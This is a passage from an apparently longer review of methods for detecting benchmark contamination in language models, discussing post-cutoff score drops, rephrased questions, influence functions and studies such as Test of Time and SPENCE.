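Easier questions could hide a real drop. A difference-in-differences check on the two DeepSeek models could reveal it, because only the newer one could have trained on papers from the first half of 2024.

For the other kind of question, the team removed words from the papers' abstracts, asked models to fill in the blanks, and had a model grade the answers. On these questions, scores did fall after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three earlier models and 0.7 to 2.3 points for three later ones.

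A possible weakness of the main experiment is that o4-mini helped write the questions, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that model-written questions are probably easier for the model that wrote them. This could raise o4-mini's scores in general, but it wouldn't obviously produce a change at the cutoff.

### Rewritten programming problems and news questions

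The team also had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench, where earlier work had found a post-cutoff drop. The model changed the names, the setting and the values in the test cases, but the same algorithm still solved each problem. One rewrite replaces round brackets with square ones, and another turns an array of numbers into a list of weights.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems. *Test of Time* graphs this result without giving figures for the gap, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop disappeared. Mistakes in the rewritten test cases are unlikely to be the main reason for the change. If a random tenth of the problems became impossible to solve, a 20-point drop would still be 18 points.

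For a third experiment, the team made multiple-choice questions from dated event descriptions in Wikipedia's archive of current events. The model o4-mini then reworded the questions but not the options or answers. The table shows the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
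| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

The drop shrank but didn't disappear for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. About two-thirds of it remained for GPT-4o-mini. Rewording moved all three results in the same direction, but they aren't independent because the models answered the same questions.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The researchers also tried to find out whether the two kinds of question draw on the source paper to different degrees. They used influence functions, which estimate how much more probable a model's answer would become if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The estimate is:

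influence ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. The gradient ∇ measures how f and L change when the model's parameters change slightly. G adjusts for how strongly different parameters affect predictions, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Influence is high when the parameter changes that help the model predict the document also make the answer more probable.

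This calculation needs the training data, so the team used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model. They chose 40 arXiv papers known to be in its training data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question from each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on the answer to each question.

| | Blank-filling | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
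| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is far too large to be chance, even with 40 papers, but it is less clear that the difference measures recall. A blank-filling question repeats most of a passage from the paper, so changes to the model that help with one will tend to help with the other. The formula would also give a high score to a document the model had never seen if it had the same wording, because the formula estimates the effect of a hypothetical change in training. Running the same test on papers outside the training data would show how much of the 77.5% comes from shared wording alone.

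### Blocked recall or a different test

These results may mean that rewriting stops models from recalling leaked text. If so, the original drops were real signs of leakage, and the rewritten questions give a better estimate of the models' clean scores. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took this view in 2025, when they presented questions with several reasoning steps as a way to resist contamination.

Alternatively, rewriting may change the difficulty of a question or the skill it tests. Filling a blank in an abstract is a different task from working out the formula in a theorem, so we can't infer much about one from a drop on the other. By 2026, the authors had become more cautious. *Test of Time* concludes that a post-cutoff drop is a fragile signal and states that the lack of a drop doesn't show a lack of contamination.

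The invented scores below show how the two explanations could be told apart for questions that exist in both wordings.

| | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Reworded, if rewording only blocks recall | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reworded, if rewording only adds difficulty | 14 | 10 | 4 |

Blocking recall lowers scores only on questions from before the cutoff, because the model had nothing to recall about later ones, whereas extra difficulty lowers scores in both periods. In the last row, the odds of a right answer fall to a ninth in both periods, and the drop in score between periods shrinks from 10 points to about 4 even though no leak was involved. Distinguishing the two effects therefore requires the scores on later questions, but *Test of Time* gives only the differences for its Wikipedia questions. Chen and colleagues came closer to this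 design with their disguised bug-fixing tasks, where one model's score fell only on the older benchmark.

The theorem questions also may not block recall very well. In one example from *Beyond Memorization*, the theorem gives a formula for a bound on where a certain kind of sequence settles. The question repeats the theorem's conditions almost word for word and asks for the formula, so a model that had memorised the theorem could write out the answer.

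A simpler explanation for the steady scores is that the models hadn't memorised many theorems. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a few copies in the training data barely raise scores. Most theorems probably appear in very few places, while abstracts appear in more because indexes and listing sites reproduce them. So the two kinds of question may differ in exposure even though they come from the same papers.

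Deliberately contaminated models give a more direct measure of how well rewording blocks recall. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, trained ten models on the items of five benchmarks and tested 20 ways of rewriting them. They used two measures:

fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model has the same result, right or wrong, in both versions

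resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models have the same result

RepliQA is the most useful of the five benchmarks for this purpose because it asks about invented people and events, which an uncontaminated model could hardly know about. After one training pass over the items, mixed with other data, results changed on 29% of the questions in their original wording. The figure was 23% when synonyms replaced some of the words, 13% when several heavier changes were combined, and 3% when the questions were translated into Chinese.

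On ordinary benchmarks, heavier rewriting also changes the results of clean models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms left those results the same on 93.5% of questions, but the combination of heavier changes left them the same on only 68.6%. One rewrite added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age that had named no country, which made the original answer wrong. Sun and colleagues found no method that did well on both measures.

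If recall alone caused the drop, these results make it slightly surprising that light changes to LiveCodeBench would remove it. But the models in this experiment had just trained on the test items, so they probably remembered the wording better than a model that had trained on a problem once among trillions of words.

### Recalling an item and knowing its period

A model can do better on questions from before its cutoff without having seen those questions or their source documents. Suppose a 2024 abstract compares a theory of dark energy with new measurements from a named survey, and the question leaves out the survey's name. A model trained on other physics papers from that year could fill in the blank because those papers cite the survey's new results. It would do worse on a similar abstract from after its cutoff, even if neither abstract was in its training data.

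The drops on fill-in-the-blank questions could come from this kind of knowledge, from recall of the abstracts, or from both. Only recall of the abstracts would count as score inflation from contamination. Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction, counting exposure as direct contamination only if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Keeping it private would not have stopped a model from learning about the survey from other sources.

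The same problem affects *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds questions automatically from facts that have recently changed. Each question comes with context, but a model that saw the fact in training still has an advantage. Most models scored lower after their cutoffs, although all the questions were constructed the same way. GPT-4o-mini's scores, for example, were steady until its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. The paper attributes the higher earlier scores to contamination, but training on ordinary news coverage of the facts would produce the same pattern. Some models' scores also began to decline before their cutoffs, possibly because the web contains less text about recent events than about older ones.

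Researchers could run a better test on a model whose training data is open. They could take abstracts from the same months and subjects, some in the training data and some not, and compare how accurately the model fills in blanks in each group. Knowledge of the period would help equally with both groups, so higher accuracy on the abstracts in the training data would point to recall. The researchers would first have to check that the papers missing from the training data weren't more obscure.

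### Rephrasing as a test for leakage

Rephrasing can also test for contamination without relying on dates. A model that has memorised a benchmark's exact wording should do worse when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, applied this test to their benchmark of 121 problems based on olympiad mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote the problem statements, and 12 models attempted both versions.

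The scores were close for every model except OpenAI's o1-mini, which did 4.0 points worse on the rewritten problems, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That difference would be significant if o1-mini had been the only model tested, but in 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one difference this clear by luck is roughly one in four. The gap was no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

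This is evidence against large inflation in the stronger models, but it provides little evidence about the weaker ones. Seven of the 12 models scored below 8% on the benchmark, so their scores could not have fallen much. The check also left out o1 and o3-mini, the two highest scorers.

A model with an inflated score can also pass a rephrasing check. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on benchmark items and compared their scores on the original items, rephrased items and entirely new ones. Among the GSM8K models that the rephrasing test flagged, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured with new questions as with rephrased ones, because the answers the models had learned partly carried over to the rephrased items. The rephrasing test did not flag most of the models trained on rephrased items.

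False alarms are also common. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases. Such a consistent drop could mean the paraphrases were slightly harder or sometimes faulty. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic check for equal meaning on about 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed.

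Individual answers also changed in both directions. For one small model on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across the wordings of each question. Overall accuracy was the same as on the original questions, but the results differed on 23% of them. Memorised wording can explain why a model gets a question right only in its original form, but not why models got many questions wrong originally and right after paraphrasing.

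Rewriting can also make a test easier. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), a clean model scored 44.2% on questions about photographs and 52.0% on an altered version. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that some model-written paraphrases of science questions added or left out information.

### Rephrasing old and new database tests

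*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used rephrasing to compare four benchmarks of different ages, in which models turn questions into database queries. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the team ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. Six models then answered the original questions and the paraphrases.

The table shows Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently accuracy falls as the paraphrases move further from the original. A value of −1 means accuracy falls at every step, and 0 means there is no consistent trend.

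| Benchmark | Released | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

The order matches the benchmarks' ages exactly, but three of them came out within 13 months of each other, years before the cutoffs of current models. The main contrast is between those three and one newer benchmark, BIRD, which Safarzadeh and colleagues say may also differ in difficulty, annotation style and distribution. BIRD may also have leaked, since it was public before the cutoffs of at least three of the six models.

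τ also ignores the size of a fall. Losing a tenth of a point at every step would give −1, just as losing 5 points would. The accuracy figures show that the falls on Spider were substantial, at more than 10 points for the most distant paraphrases. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the paraphrases instead, the three models tested lost 6 to 8 points. The trend survived the change, but its size evidently depends on who writes the paraphrases.

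The team checked several other explanations. Paraphrase length varied little with rank, and for one model the fall remained among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. Reviewers checked paraphrases of 100 Spider questions and judged over 85% equivalent to the original, with no clear pattern by rank. Faulty paraphrases could still account for several points of the fall.

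GPT-5's paraphrases could also affect the comparison with BIRD, because GPT-5 saw the correct database query and had to describe what it does. One BIRD question asks about schools under an "Elementary School District", and its paraphrase replaces this with "DOC 52", the code used in the query. BIRD's notes supply the same code, so the model being tested may already have had this hint. But if paraphrases often bring a question closer to its query, they would help most on a benchmark with obscure codes, and BIRD's scores could stay steady even if models had memorised the original questions.
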